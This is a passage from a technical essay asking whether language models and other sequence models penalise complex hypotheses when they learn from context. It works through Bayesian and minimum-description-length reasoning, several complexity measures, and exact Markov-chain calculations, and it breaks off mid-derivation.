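# Do language models penalise complex hypotheses when they infer structure from context?

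## What it means to penalise complexity

A sequence model assigns probabilities to the next item in a sequence given the items before it. Language models do this for text. Suppose such a model receives the context "2, 4, 8". If the rule is doubling, the next number is 16. But the formula n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and its fourth value is 14. Both rules fit the three numbers, so fit alone gives no reason to expect 16 rather than 14.

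Most people would still expect 16. MacKay (2003) discusses a similar case in a textbook chapter on Occam's razor, the principle of favouring the simpler of two adequate explanations. His sequence is −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" continues it with 15 and 19, while a cubic rule that fits all four numbers just as well continues it with −19.9 and 1043.8. MacKay assumes that his readers will find the cubic less plausible, and asks why they should. We can also ask whether sequence models favour the simpler rule, how strongly, and why.

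In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a trained sequence model that infers a statistical model from a dataset in its context. A hypothesis is one specific rule or process that could have produced the context, such as "start at 2 and keep doubling". A hypothesis class is a family of hypotheses of the same form, such as all quadratic formulas. (Statisticians often call this family a "model", which is easily confused with the neural network.) An ambiguous context is a set of examples that a simple and a complex hypothesis fit equally well. A complexity penalty is any reduction in a hypothesis's weight because it is complex, whatever mechanism produces the reduction.

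Learning from examples normally involves this kind of ambiguity. Grünwald (2004) points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that for any n points, some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through all of them. So a predictor that favours one continuation over others is in effect weighting some rules above others, even if it contains nothing like a list of rules. Testing for a complexity penalty means checking whether these weights fall as the rules become more complex.

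### Priors, likelihoods and posteriors

Bayesian inference makes the weighting explicit. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, a review of Occam's razor written for physicists, sets out the standard pieces. The prior, P(H), is the probability of a hypothesis H before any data arrive. The likelihood, P(D | H), is the probability that H gives to the data D. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the probability of H once the data are in:

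P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Doubling and n² − n + 2 both produce "2, 4, 8" deterministically, so each gives the observed numbers a likelihood of 1, and the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds. If a Bayesian learner choosing between these rules favours 16 over 14 as the next number, it must have given doubling a higher prior probability.

A Bayesian learner also predicts by averaging the predictions of all hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior. If doubling starts out 64 times as probable as the quadratic formula, and these are the only two rules considered, the learner gives 16 a probability of 64/65, or about 98.5%, and gives 14 the remainder. An experimenter can use that remainder to learn about the size of the penalty, which the most probable answer alone does not show.

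Comparing whole classes takes one more quantity. The marginal likelihood of a class M is the probability that the class gives the data, averaged over all its parameter settings θ:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

Fowlie calls the marginal likelihood the evidence, as many physicists do. The ratio of two classes' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, and multiplying it by the prior odds between the classes gives the posterior odds. Because a marginal likelihood is an average over the hypotheses in a class, one excellent hypothesis raises it only a little if the data were very improbable under most of the others.

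### The same trade-off in bits

The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, reaches a similar trade-off by way of data compression. Its simplest form uses a two-part code: one first writes down a hypothesis, then writes down the data with the hypothesis's help. MDL chooses the hypothesis that minimises the total

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits for the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number of bits for the data given the hypothesis. A rule that fits badly leaves many errors to spell out, which makes L(D | H) long. A very elaborate rule may leave no errors and still lose, because L(H) is long. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put the condition plainly: the code penalises a complex model unless the model shortens the description of the data.

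For any hypothesis that assigns probabilities, Grünwald regards −log₂ P(D | H) as the only reasonable choice of L(D | H), since it gives likely data short codes. L(H) is harder to choose because the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) likewise stresses how much freedom the designer of a two-part code has.

A result about codes connects this bookkeeping to Bayes. Take any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends. Kraft's inequality, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use for the same purpose, says that if one computes 2 to the power of minus the length for every codeword, the results add up to at most 1. They therefore behave like probabilities. In the other direction, any probability distribution defines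 a code whose lengths are −log₂ of the probabilities, and no code does better by more than about a bit. So one may set L(H) = −log₂ P(H), and then

L(H) + L(D | H) = −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D | H) = −log₂ [P(H) × P(D | H)]

The product in the bracket is the numerator of Bayes' theorem. The denominator P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, so the hypothesis with the shortest total description also has the highest posterior.

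Suppose a code uses 10 bits to describe the doubling rule and 16 bits to describe n² − n + 2. Both rules fit the data exactly, so L(D | H) is zero for both and the totals are 10 and 16 bits. The 6-bit gap corresponds to odds of 2⁶, or 64 to 1, the figure used above. These bit counts are invented, and a code with a short symbol for quadratics could reverse their order. How far complexity depends on the description language is a separate problem.

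MDL and Bayesian inference match only in part. A two-part code commits to one hypothesis, whereas a Bayesian learner averages over many. Grünwald also rejects the common claim that MDL is just a special case of Bayesian inference. He treats a prior as a device for getting short codes that need not express anyone's belief, and he regards choosing simple models for small samples as a strategy rather than a claim that simple models are more likely to be true. Similarly, a neural network's predictions could show a complexity penalty even if nothing in the network amounts to a belief that the world is simple.

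Solomonoff's prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, takes the idea to its extreme. It treats every computer program as a candidate explanation and gives each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every additional bit halves the weight. The length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. As Finzi and colleagues recall, changing the programming language alters this complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the sequence. For a context as short as "2, 4, 8", that constant can be larger than every other term in the comparison. No one can compute the prior exactly, because no program finds the shortest program for every possible sequence. It therefore serves as an ideal to approximate, and experimenters need a more practical measure.

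One more code avoids writing down a hypothesis at all. A prequential code encodes each item with the predictions of a learner that has seen only the earlier items. For data d₁ to dₙ its length is

L_preq(D) = − Σᵢ log₂ p(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

Yang and colleagues explain it with a sender and a receiver who share the same learning procedure. After each item, the receiver updates exactly as the sender did, so both always hold the same predictor and the sender never has to transmit its parameters. A complex rule still adds bits to the code, because the learner predicts poorly until it has learned the rule. Yang and colleagues define the code's regret as the bits it uses beyond what the fully trained predictor would have needed for the same data, and they treat this surplus as the counterpart of L(H). The formula also suits the study of language models because, as Elmoznino and colleagues show, training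 these models minimises the same kind of sum.

The prequential code length of a Bayesian learner that averages over the hypotheses in a class equals −log₂ of the class's marginal likelihood, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its items, each given the items before it. The marginal likelihood therefore measures how well the class predicted the sequence item by item.

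### Two sources of a penalty

A Bayesian learner can penalise complexity in two ways, both described in *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025). It can give the simpler model a higher prior, and the Bayes factor embodies Occam's razor even without such a prior.

An explicit simplicity prior gives simpler hypotheses or classes more probability before any data arrive. Fowlie credits Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys with imposing Occam's razor directly in 1921, through priors that favoured simpler models. Grünwald notes that no prior can be uniform over an infinite list of classes, so any prior must favour some classes over others, although the probabilities can fall very slowly.

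The automatic Occam penalty needs no such assignment. Jaynes in 1979, and Smith and Spiegelhalter independently in 1980, found that a flexible class can end up less probable than a simpler one even when both start with equal probability. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a flexible model can fit many possible datasets, so it has to spread its probability over all of them and may have little left for the one that occurred. *The Human Kernel* (2015) gives the example of the sequence 9, 15, 21. At equal prior odds, the marginal likelihood makes the next number millions of times more likely to be 27 than 149.5.

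Fowlie illustrates the mechanism by comparing two laws for the height of a falling object, a quadratic with two unknown parameters and a cubic with three. Four measurements favour the quadratic by a factor of about 120, and most of that factor comes from the third measurement. The first two roughly fix the quadratic's parameters, so it predicts a narrow range of heights for the third, while the cubic still allows a wide range.

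This penalty is automatic, but it varies with the prior. Fowlie's result assumes that the cubic coefficient could plausibly be large. When he narrows the prior on that coefficient until only tiny values remain, the cubic law predicts almost the same data as the quadratic, and the Bayes factor no longer favours either. The penalty therefore depends on the range of data a class makes plausible, and the number of parameters is only a rough guide to that range.

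How the two sources relate depends on what one treats as equal. When doubling and n² − n + 2 are compared as individual hypotheses, neither has free parameters to average over, so there is no automatic penalty, and a preference for 16 can come only from the prior. Suppose instead that doubling belongs to a class of a hundred rules and the quadratic formula to a class of ten thousand, with equal priors for the two classes and equal weights for the rules within each. If each is the only rule in its class that begins 2, 4, 8, doubling comes out a hundred times as probable. This penalty is automatic when the classes are compared, but it looks like an explicit prior when the individual rules are compared, because doubling started with a hundredth of its class's probability and the quadratic formula with a ten-thousandth.

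So an experimenter cannot tell from a single prediction which source is at work, but longer contexts can help. An explicit prior on classes penalises the complex class by the same number of bits however much data arrive. Grünwald shows that, for classes with continuous parameters, the automatic penalty typically grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. If the complex class really does fit better, its advantage normally grows in proportion to the data and eventually outweighs either penalty, so a learner that penalises complexity will still adopt a complex hypothesis once the evidence for it is strong enough.

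Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, designed an experiment in which the explicit prior cancels out. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the last few. Chains of order 1, where only the last symbol matters, and chains of a higher order appeared equally often in training. An ideal learner therefore gives both orders the same prior, so any preference it has between them comes from the marginal likelihood.

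### Three places where a preference may appear

The claim that neural networks favour simplicity may concern the function that a network learns during training. Many settings of the weights can fit the training data, and training may tend to find ones that compute something simple. Elmoznino and colleagues cite earlier work that reports this tendency in networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method. Yang and colleagues also study training. On two standard image datasets, they found that the regret of a network's prequential code tracks its generalisation error, with correlations above 0.9. Their measurements concern what the weights learn from a training set and do not cover what a trained model does with a prompt.

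The preference may instead lie in the predictions that a model makes from a context, with its weights fixed. The choice between 16 and 14 and the experiment by Deora and colleagues both concern this kind of preference. Whether models have it is the main question, because it is the one that in-context learning raises and about which Bayesian inference and MDL make definite predictions.

A preference may also show up in the explanations a model writes. A language model asked for the rule behind "2, 4, 8" might write "each number is twice the one before". The model predicts this sentence word by word, so the sentence's probability depends partly on how people usually phrase such answers. A model could write it and still give 14 a sizeable probability as the next number, or it could reliably predict 16 but describe the rule badly.

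Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on the higher-order chains, then tested them on sequences from order-1 chains. The networks kept using the higher-order statistics they had learned, so their predictions did not follow the simpler order-1 statistics most closely. If gradient descent has a bias towards simple functions, that bias did not produce a preference for simple hypotheses in context here. It might even have worked against such a preference, since a network that always applies the same statistics arguably computes a simpler function than a network that first infers the order of the chain.

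### What a tester has to settle

Anyone who wants to know whether a sequence model penalises complex hypotheses in its predictions has several questions to answer:

1. What counts as complex? A ranking of hypotheses that changes with the notation cannot support much of a conclusion.
2. What would an ideal learner predict from the same context? A preference for 16 means little until one knows how strong it ought to be under a stated prior.
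3. Do small transformers match that ideal when the experimenter controls everything they trained on?
4. If they do, what in their training produces the preference: the frequencies of the tasks, the training objective or the network itself?
5. Do pretrained language models behave the same way on rules and concepts, when outsiders seldom know in detail what the training data contained?
6. Do the explanations that these models write out favour simple hypotheses, and do they agree with the models' own predictions?
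7. Could the model have reached the same answers by pattern matching, that is, from surface features of the context and without weighing hypotheses at all? On this last count "2, 4, 8" would make a poor experiment. The string "2, 4, 8, 16" is common in ordinary text, and a model could continue it from memory.

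## Choosing a measure of complexity

In the earlier example, doubling counted as simpler than n² − n + 2 only because an invented code gave it a shorter description. A real test needs a measure that researchers can compute and justify. They use several, which apply to different kinds of object: operator counts to a rule written as a formula, parameter counts to a hypothesis class, Lempel–Ziv complexity to a string of symbols, and sensitivity to a function from inputs to outputs. A tester therefore has to decide how to represent two hypotheses before measuring them, and the choice of representation and the choice of measure can each change which hypothesis counts as simpler.

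### Operators in the shortest formula

A common measure of the complexity of a yes-or-no rule is the number of operators in the shortest formula that expresses it. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, used this measure to grade number concepts for language models. For example, "between 5 and 10" becomes (x > 5) AND (10 > x), which has three operators. The measure suits rules that people would naturally write as formulas, and anyone can check the count, but the count depends on which operators the researcher chooses to allow.

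Which of two rules is more complex can depend on the operators available in the language used to write them. In a language with AND, OR and NOT, exclusive-or ("a or b but not both") takes five operators when written as a list of the cases in which it holds, (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b), and four when written as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). The rule "a and b and c" takes two, so exclusive-or is more complex on either count. If exclusive-or is added to the language as an operator, it takes only one, while "a and b and c" still takes two, so the ranking reverses.

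The gap between five and four also matters in practice. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) used a standard algorithm to reduce a function to a short list of cases, then counted the operations in the result. This method is convenient, but it overstates the complexity of rules, such as exclusive-or, whose most compact formula is not a list of cases.

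The choice of operators also matters beyond hand-picked cases. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reviews a calculation over 65,536 categories, which are all the ways of sorting the combinations of four binary features into yes and no. With nine operators, every category has a formula of at most eight symbols. With NAND ("not both") alone, some need sixteen, and with only OR and NOT, some need thirty-five. Carcassi and Szymanik used simulations to test whether a learner's own operators can be inferred from which categories it finds easy, and this succeeded in well under one per cent of experiments.

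### Why no language makes everything simple

Could a clever enough language make every hypothesis short? A counting argument rules this out. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, define a complexity measure as any assignment of lengths ℓ(f) to hypotheses f that satisfies Kraft's inequality:

Σ 2^−ℓ(f) ≤ 1

Suppose N hypotheses have descriptions of k bits or fewer. Each adds at least 2^−k to the sum, so N × 2^−k is at most 1, and N is at most 2^k. In any language, therefore, at most 256 of the 65,536 categories can have descriptions of eight bits or fewer, and at least three quarters must have descriptions of fifteen bits or more.

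This is consistent with the nine-operator language, where eight symbols are enough for everything, because a language with more operators needs more bits to specify each one. In the exclusive-or example, picking one of three operators takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and picking one of four takes 2 bits. If we ignore the bits needed to name the variables, the new operator cuts exclusive-or from 6.3 bits to 2 but raises "a and b and c" from 3.2 bits to 4. Shortening some descriptions therefore lengthens others, which counting operators alone doesn't show.

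### Free parameters

Hypothesis classes with continuous parameters have no shortest formula whose length can be measured, so statisticians often count free parameters instead. A Markov chain of order s over V symbols has V^s contexts of s symbols. Each context needs a probability for every next symbol, and because these probabilities sum to 1, only V − 1 are free, which gives V^s(V − 1) parameters in total. With three symbols, this is 6 parameters for order 1, 18 for order 2 and 54 for order 3. The count works well for nested classes like these. Every order-1 chain is also an order-2 chain that ignores the older symbol, so the extra parameters add flexibility.

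However, a parameter count describes a class of hypotheses and can mislead about a single one. The rule "repeat the symbol from three steps back" takes only a few words to state, but it is an order-3 Markov chain, and the class of such chains over three symbols has 54 parameters.

Outside nested families, the number of parameters may not track flexibility. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, recall a standard counterexample, the curves sin(αx), which have the single parameter α. For any number of suitably placed points, some value of α makes the curve positive at exactly the points one wants and negative at the rest, so the family has infinite VC dimension.

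### Shortest programs and the invariance theorem

Programs are the most general description language, because they can express any rule that a computer can follow. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, is uncomputable in general. But a researcher can fix a small machine, run all the programs up to some length and record the shortest one for each output, as *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) does with a machine called F. This suits short symbolic tasks but soon takes too much computation for longer ones, because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length.

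Choosing a machine raises the same problem as choosing operators, and the invariance theorem limits how bad the problem can get. For any two universal machines U₁ and U₂ there is a constant C such that, for every string x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

where K₁ and K₂ are the Kolmogorov complexities on the two machines. The proof rests on interpreters. Someone can write a program for U₁ that reads and runs programs for U₂. Placed in front of any U₂ program, it makes a U₁ program with the same output, so switching to U₁ never costs more than the interpreter's length. The same argument works in the other direction, and C is the length of the longer interpreter.

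For a very long sequence C hardly matters, but prompts are short. Suppose rule A has a shorter program than rule B on U₁. Moving to U₂ might lengthen A's program by C and shorten B's by C, so the theorem guarantees the same ranking only if the gap was larger than 2C. If C were 100 bits, only gaps above 200 bits would be safe. The labels in a prompt with twenty yes/no examples take at most about 20 bits to list, and the rules anyone would seriously compare on such a prompt will rarely differ by 200 bits. When the context is ambiguous, both rules fit the examples, so the data can't offset the effect of changing machines.

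The theorem also does not settle how to encode the objects being measured. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik study quantifiers, words such as "most" and "every", and point out that a researcher must first write each quantifier as a binary string. Different encodings can rank the same quantifiers differently by complexity.

### Compressing strings

Compression algorithms provide an easily computed substitute for the shortest program. The best known, which dates back to Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv in 1976, cuts a string into pieces called factors. *Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rule as finding, at each step, the longest match with the text so far and extending it by one new symbol. The complexity is the number of factors times log₂ of the string's length, where the logarithm is roughly the number of bits needed to point back to each match.

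The regular 16-bit string 0101010101010101 splits into three factors. The first two are 0 and 1, since neither has appeared before. Every later bit repeats the one two places earlier, so the remaining fourteen bits form a single factor. The score is the number of factors times log₂ 16, which is 4, so this string scores 12 bits. The irregular string 0001101001000101 splits into six factors (0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101) and scores 24 bits. The ranking matches intuition, but 24 bits is more than the 16 bits in the string itself. At this length the score can rank strings but can't serve as an actual description length.

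Even the ranking depends on the algorithm. In 1978 Lempel and Ziv published a variant in which each factor is the shortest piece that differs from all earlier factors, and m factors give a score of m log₂ m. It cuts both strings into seven factors. Another measure, block entropy, looks at how evenly the possible blocks of a fixed length occur. The formulas that Erturk and colleagues give for these measures produce the following scores for the two strings, in bits:

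| Measure | 0101010101010101 | 0001101001000101 |
|---|---|---|
| Lempel–Ziv, 1976 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Lempel–Ziv, 1978 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Entropy of single bits | 16.0 | 15.3 |
| Entropy of overlapping pairs | 8.0 | 14.6 |

Single-bit entropy puts the regular string slightly ahead in complexity, because exactly half of its bits are ones.

Longer strings reduce such accidents but don't eliminate them. Erturk and colleagues flipped one bit in strings of 200 bits, which they sampled so that every level of complexity had equal weight. On average, the flip changed the 1978 score by 36 and the 1976 score by 7.8. With the 1978 variant, a single stray symbol can make a simple string look much more complex.

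Compression scores suit sequences whose regularity consists of repeats, but they miss other kinds of regularity. A short program can generate the digits of π, but Valle Pérez and colleagues note that Lempel–Ziv complexity fails on them. The same group applied the measure to functions by listing a function's outputs for all inputs as one long string. The score then depends partly on the order of the list, which is not a property of the function.

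### Sensitivity to single changes

The sensitivity of a function of n binary inputs is the probability that its output changes when you pick a random input and flip one of its bits at random. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses this normalised form. Measuring sensitivity requires neither a formula nor a compressor. For "a and b and c", a flip changes the output only when the other two inputs are both true, so the sensitivity is 1/4. Parity, the function that tells whether the number of ones is odd or even, changes with every flip, so it has the maximum sensitivity of 1. Adding exclusive-or, which is parity on two inputs, to the list of logical operators does not change parity's sensitivity.

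Sensitivity suits functions with many inputs because researchers can estimate it by sampling. Bhattamishra and colleagues used 10,000 random bit strings wherever the inputs were longer than ten bits. Functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, as Bhattamishra and colleagues say, but a function with low Kolmogorov complexity can still have high sensitivity. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, yet "Is the number of ones odd?" describes it in a few words. Sensitivity also depends on the encoding. Recoding the inputs so that one bit records the parity of the original string makes parity depend on that bit alone, which lowers its sensitivity from 1 to 1/n.

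### Code length under a language model

Rules in ordinary language, such as "things you would take on a camping trip", are harder to measure because they have no agreed formula. One option is to add up −log₂ of the probability that a language model gives to each word of the rule, given the words before it. This works for any text and draws on a great deal of background knowledge.

Measuring a hypothesis's complexity by its code length under a language model is circular if that model is also the one being tested. The wording with the shorter code is, by definition, the one to which the model assigns more probability, so finding that the model prefers it only repeats the definition. Even a model that assigned more probability to complicated rules would pass this test.

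The test is less circular if the tester measures the code length of a rule's wording and then tests the model's predictions from examples, because a model might give the wording a short code without predicting by the rule. But familiarity could still drive both results, since common rules have common wordings. Taking the code lengths from a different model is of limited help if both models learned from similar text.

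Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose ease of learning as a measure. They train networks on the meanings of invented words and record how fast the networks learn. Networks learned "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", for example. This measure requires no list of operators, and they report that the order of quantifiers by ease of learning stays largely the same across two quite different network designs. They concede that no order can hold for all learners on all conceivable meanings. They ask why natural languages have the quantifiers they have, and for that question the measure may well be better than operator counts. Using it to test whether networks favour simple rules would be circular, however, since "simple" would mean "easy for networks to learn".

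### Epiplexity and limited computation

Kolmogorov complexity does not measure how long a program takes to run or how hard the program is to find. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string. If the generator is good, no fast procedure can distinguish that string from a truly random one. Knowing that the string has a short description therefore gives little help in predicting how a neural network will respond to it.

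Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for learners with limited computation. Fix a time limit T. Among all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

This is the two-part code of MDL with a time limit added. The epiplexity of the data is |P|, the length of the selected program in bits, and is meant to capture the structure that a learner could extract. The time-bounded entropy is the second term, the number of bits still needed to encode the data given that program, and is meant to capture whatever still looks random to the learner.

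Suppose a generator stretches a seed of k bits into n bits. An observer with unlimited time can describe the output completely using k bits plus the length of the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer whose running time is polynomial in the length of the data, the entropy is close to n and the epiplexity is close to a small constant, so the output looks like noise with nothing to learn. The string 0101… also has low epiplexity, but because its pattern is trivial. Low epiplexity is therefore not enough to identify a simple hypothesis, and a tester also needs the entropy to tell a trivial pattern from one the observer cannot detect.

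Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. One estimate is the regret of a network's prequential code, which is the area between its loss curve and its final loss. A more rigorous method trains a student network on data from a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions. The loss-curve estimate is usually larger, but the two correlate well across datasets. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally gives a signal that takes little compute per batch and can be used to train a network directly.

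A tester could estimate the epiplexity of the data that each hypothesis generates. The estimate would still depend on how a particular kind of network learns, so using it to test that same kind of network would again be partly circular.

### Is the preference an assumption about the world?

A complexity measure can determine which of two hypotheses is simpler, but it gives no reason to expect the simpler one to predict better. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this objection to a popular account of why large neural networks work. These networks can fit their training data perfectly, even when the labels are random, so classical statistics would predict poor results on new data. Many researchers answer that training tends to pick a simple function from all those that fit. By "simple" they mean smooth, low in norm (roughly, with small weights), or low in Kolmogorov complexity.

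Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this changes what "simple" refers to. A theorem in classical learning theory shows that if a class of functions has a limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels, then with enough data its members' errors on the training sample are close to their errors on new cases. This holds even for a small class of complicated functions. The newer accounts instead rank individual functions. That ranking depends on the language used to describe the functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for it. They argue that preferring low norm or low Kolmogorov complexity is a substantive assumption about which functions suit the problem, and that calling it "Occam's razor" makes it look like an established principle.

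A defender might point out that bounds for individual hypotheses do exist. Yang, Li and colleagues state a standard one. Suppose a learner always picks the shortest hypothesis that fits n independent examples, and the true rule takes k bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error rate is at most

(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With 200 examples and 95% confidence, the error bound is about 5% for a 10-bit rule and about 36% for a 100-bit rule. But the bound holds for every language that satisfies Kraft's inequality, including those in which bizarre rules are short. It is useful only if the true rule is short in the chosen language, which depends on the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues make much the same argument about a related family of bounds. I think this argument refutes any claim that the mathematics alone favours simplicity.

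Defenders could also accept that they are making an assumption and argue for it. Sterkenburg and colleagues sketch several ways to do so. One is to posit that the world itself is simple, much as the philosopher E. K. Chen treats simplicity as a basic guide to the laws of nature, but Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that such a general claim explains much. Another is to argue that people may introduce simple patterns into datasets when they choose what to record and how to classify it, although this fits text gathered from the internet less well. Defenders can also limit their claim to particular domains. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that real images have specific statistical regularities that deep networks are good at exploiting. Such arguments must be made case by case, and Teney and colleagues have found that a simplicity bias is not useful for every task.

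Researchers can still test whether a model favours hypotheses with short formulas, whether or not that preference is a good one. In experiments with artificial data, they also choose which hypotheses generate the contexts and how often, so they can calculate whether favouring simpler hypotheses improves the model's inferences. Whether it does so for natural text remains an open question.

### Fixing the measure before the test

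A researcher who tries enough measures will probably find one on which a model seems to favour simplicity. Researchers therefore need to choose the measure before testing the model, along with the list of operators or the machine, and the encoding of the inputs. The hypotheses also need to make different predictions often enough for researchers to tell them apart. As Wang and colleagues point out, "x > 5" and "x > 5 and x ≠ 7" differ only at x = 7, so a model that had learned the wrong one would score almost as well.

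It is safer to compute several measures of different kinds, because a result that holds on all of them does not depend on one choice of description language. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared five measures on functions sampled from a small network and found that all five correlated, though they were sensitive to different regularities.

Pairs of hypotheses on which the measures disagree are worth reporting separately, because an average over all pairs would hide them. If a model favours "a and b and c" over exclusive-or, its preference matches the rankings given by sensitivity and by a count of AND, OR and NOT, but contradicts the ranking given by a language with exclusive-or built in. Enough pairs like this would show which measure of simplicity, if any, the model's preferences follow.

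## Working out what an ideal learner would predict

To judge how strongly a model should prefer the simpler class, a tester needs a reference predictor, which is an exact Bayesian calculation of what the model should have predicted under a stated prior.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, explain why the ideal learner is a natural yardstick for models trained to predict the next item. Suppose that every training sequence comes from a new source, drawn from a known family under a known prior. The ideal learner knows the family and the prior but not which source produced the current sequence. No predictor that sees the same items has a smaller expected log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the item that actually comes next. Training minimises this loss, so a well-trained model should come close to the ideal learner. The guarantee holds on average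 over the prior, so some other predictor may do better on sequences from one hand-picked source.

### Sixteen transitions, counted exactly

In small cases the calculation needs only factorials. One such case compares two classes of chain that generate sequences of zeros and ones. Order-0 chains ignore all earlier symbols and have one parameter, the probability of a 1. Order-1 chains have two parameters, the probability of a 1 after a 0 and the probability of a 1 after a 1. Every parameter has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and the two classes have equal prior odds. The calculation takes the first symbol as given and scores the sixteen transitions that follow.

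Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler, in *Inferring Markov Chains*, give the exact marginal likelihood for chains of any order. With two symbols and uniform priors, a context that is followed by a zeros and b ones contributes

∫ pᵇ (1 − p)ᵃ dp = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

and the marginal likelihood is the product of these terms over all contexts. For order 0 there is a single, empty context.

First suppose that each of the four transitions (00, 01, 10 and 11) occurs four times, as in 00110011001100110. The sixteen scored symbols are eight zeros and eight ones, so order 0 has marginal likelihood 8! 8!/17! = 1/218,790. For order 1, each of the two contexts contributes 4! 4!/9! = 1/630, and the product is 1/396,900. Order 0 is favoured by a factor of 1.81, or 0.86 bits. Both classes have the same maximum likelihood, 1/65,536, reached when every probability is one half. Averaging over the parameters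 lowers this by a factor of 3.3 for order 0 and 6.1 for order 1, which accounts for all of order 0's advantage.

Now suppose that the symbols alternate, as in 01010101010101010. There are still eight zeros and eight ones to predict, so the marginal likelihood under order 0 is still 1/218,790. But 0 is always followed by 1, and 1 by 0, so each of the two contexts in the order-1 chain contributes 8! 0!/9! = 1/9. The marginal likelihood under order 1 is therefore 1/81, which favours order 1 by 11.4 bits.

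The balanced sequence also follows a regular pattern, repeating 0011. Neither class can use this pattern, because predicting the next symbol requires knowing the previous two. If the tester adds order-2 chains to the comparison and scores the last fifteen symbols, order 2 beats order 0 by 7.7 bits. The ideal answer therefore depends on which classes the tester compares.

### How the lead changes with length

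The same calculation for longer sequences of both kinds gives the following leads, in bits. The "approximate" columns use a formula derived below.

| Transitions | Balanced: order 0 leads by | Approximate | Alternating: order 1 leads by | Approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.86 | 2 | 11.4 | 14 |
| 64 | 1.72 | 3 | 56.6 | 61 |
| 256 | 2.69 | 4 | 245.7 | 252 |
| 1,024 | 3.68 | 5 | 1,010.7 | 1,019 |

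Quadrupling the data adds about one bit to the simple class's lead if that class is adequate, but roughly quadruples its deficit if it is false.

This asymmetry comes from how the errors add up. On the alternating sequence, order 0 can do no better than give each symbol a probability of one half, so its loss grows by one bit with every symbol. Order 1 can also describe the balanced sequence, but it learns more slowly because it has an extra parameter to estimate. The extra loss from estimation error at step t shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so the total up to step T grows like log T.

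A false simple class falls behind more slowly when it is closer to the truth. If 60% of the symbols in a sequence repeat the one before, equally often for zeros and ones, ignoring the dependence raises the average prediction loss by only about 0.03 bits per symbol. By exact calculation, order 0 is ahead by 0.46 bits after 20 transitions and 0.16 bits after 50, but behind by 0.82 bits after 100 and 3.2 bits after 200. A model that leaned towards order 0 on the shorter sequences would therefore be behaving like an ideal learner.

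The same pattern holds for nested classes in general. *Occam Factor for Gaussian Models With Unknown Variance Structure* (2021) proves that the log Bayes factor grows linearly with the amount of data when the larger Gaussian model is true and logarithmically when the smaller one is. *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (2023) cites Dawid's result that the Bayes factor for the smaller model, when that model is true, grows with the square root of the sample size. In the balanced example, the odds for order 0 likewise approach √(T/2π).

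Consonni, Forster and La Rocca (2013), in *The Whetstone and the Alum Block*, point out that the slow rate applies to priors that give positive density to the point where the larger class coincides with the smaller one. If the prior density falls to zero there, evidence for a true simple class builds up faster. So if an experimenter leaves nearly simple tasks out of the complex training category, an ideal learner's predictions change.

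### Deriving the log T penalty

A marginal likelihood is an average over parameter settings, and with plenty of data only the settings near the best fit contribute much to it. For a single probability p and T observations, the likelihood is close to a bell curve around the best value, with a width of about √(p(1−p)/T). With a uniform prior, the share of settings that fit well is therefore proportional to 1/√T. With k parameters, the share is proportional to T^(−k/2), provided the fraction of observations that bear on each parameter stays fixed as T grows.

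The average is roughly the best likelihood multiplied by this share. Taking logarithms, and inserting the V^s(V − 1) free parameters of an order-s chain over V symbols, gives

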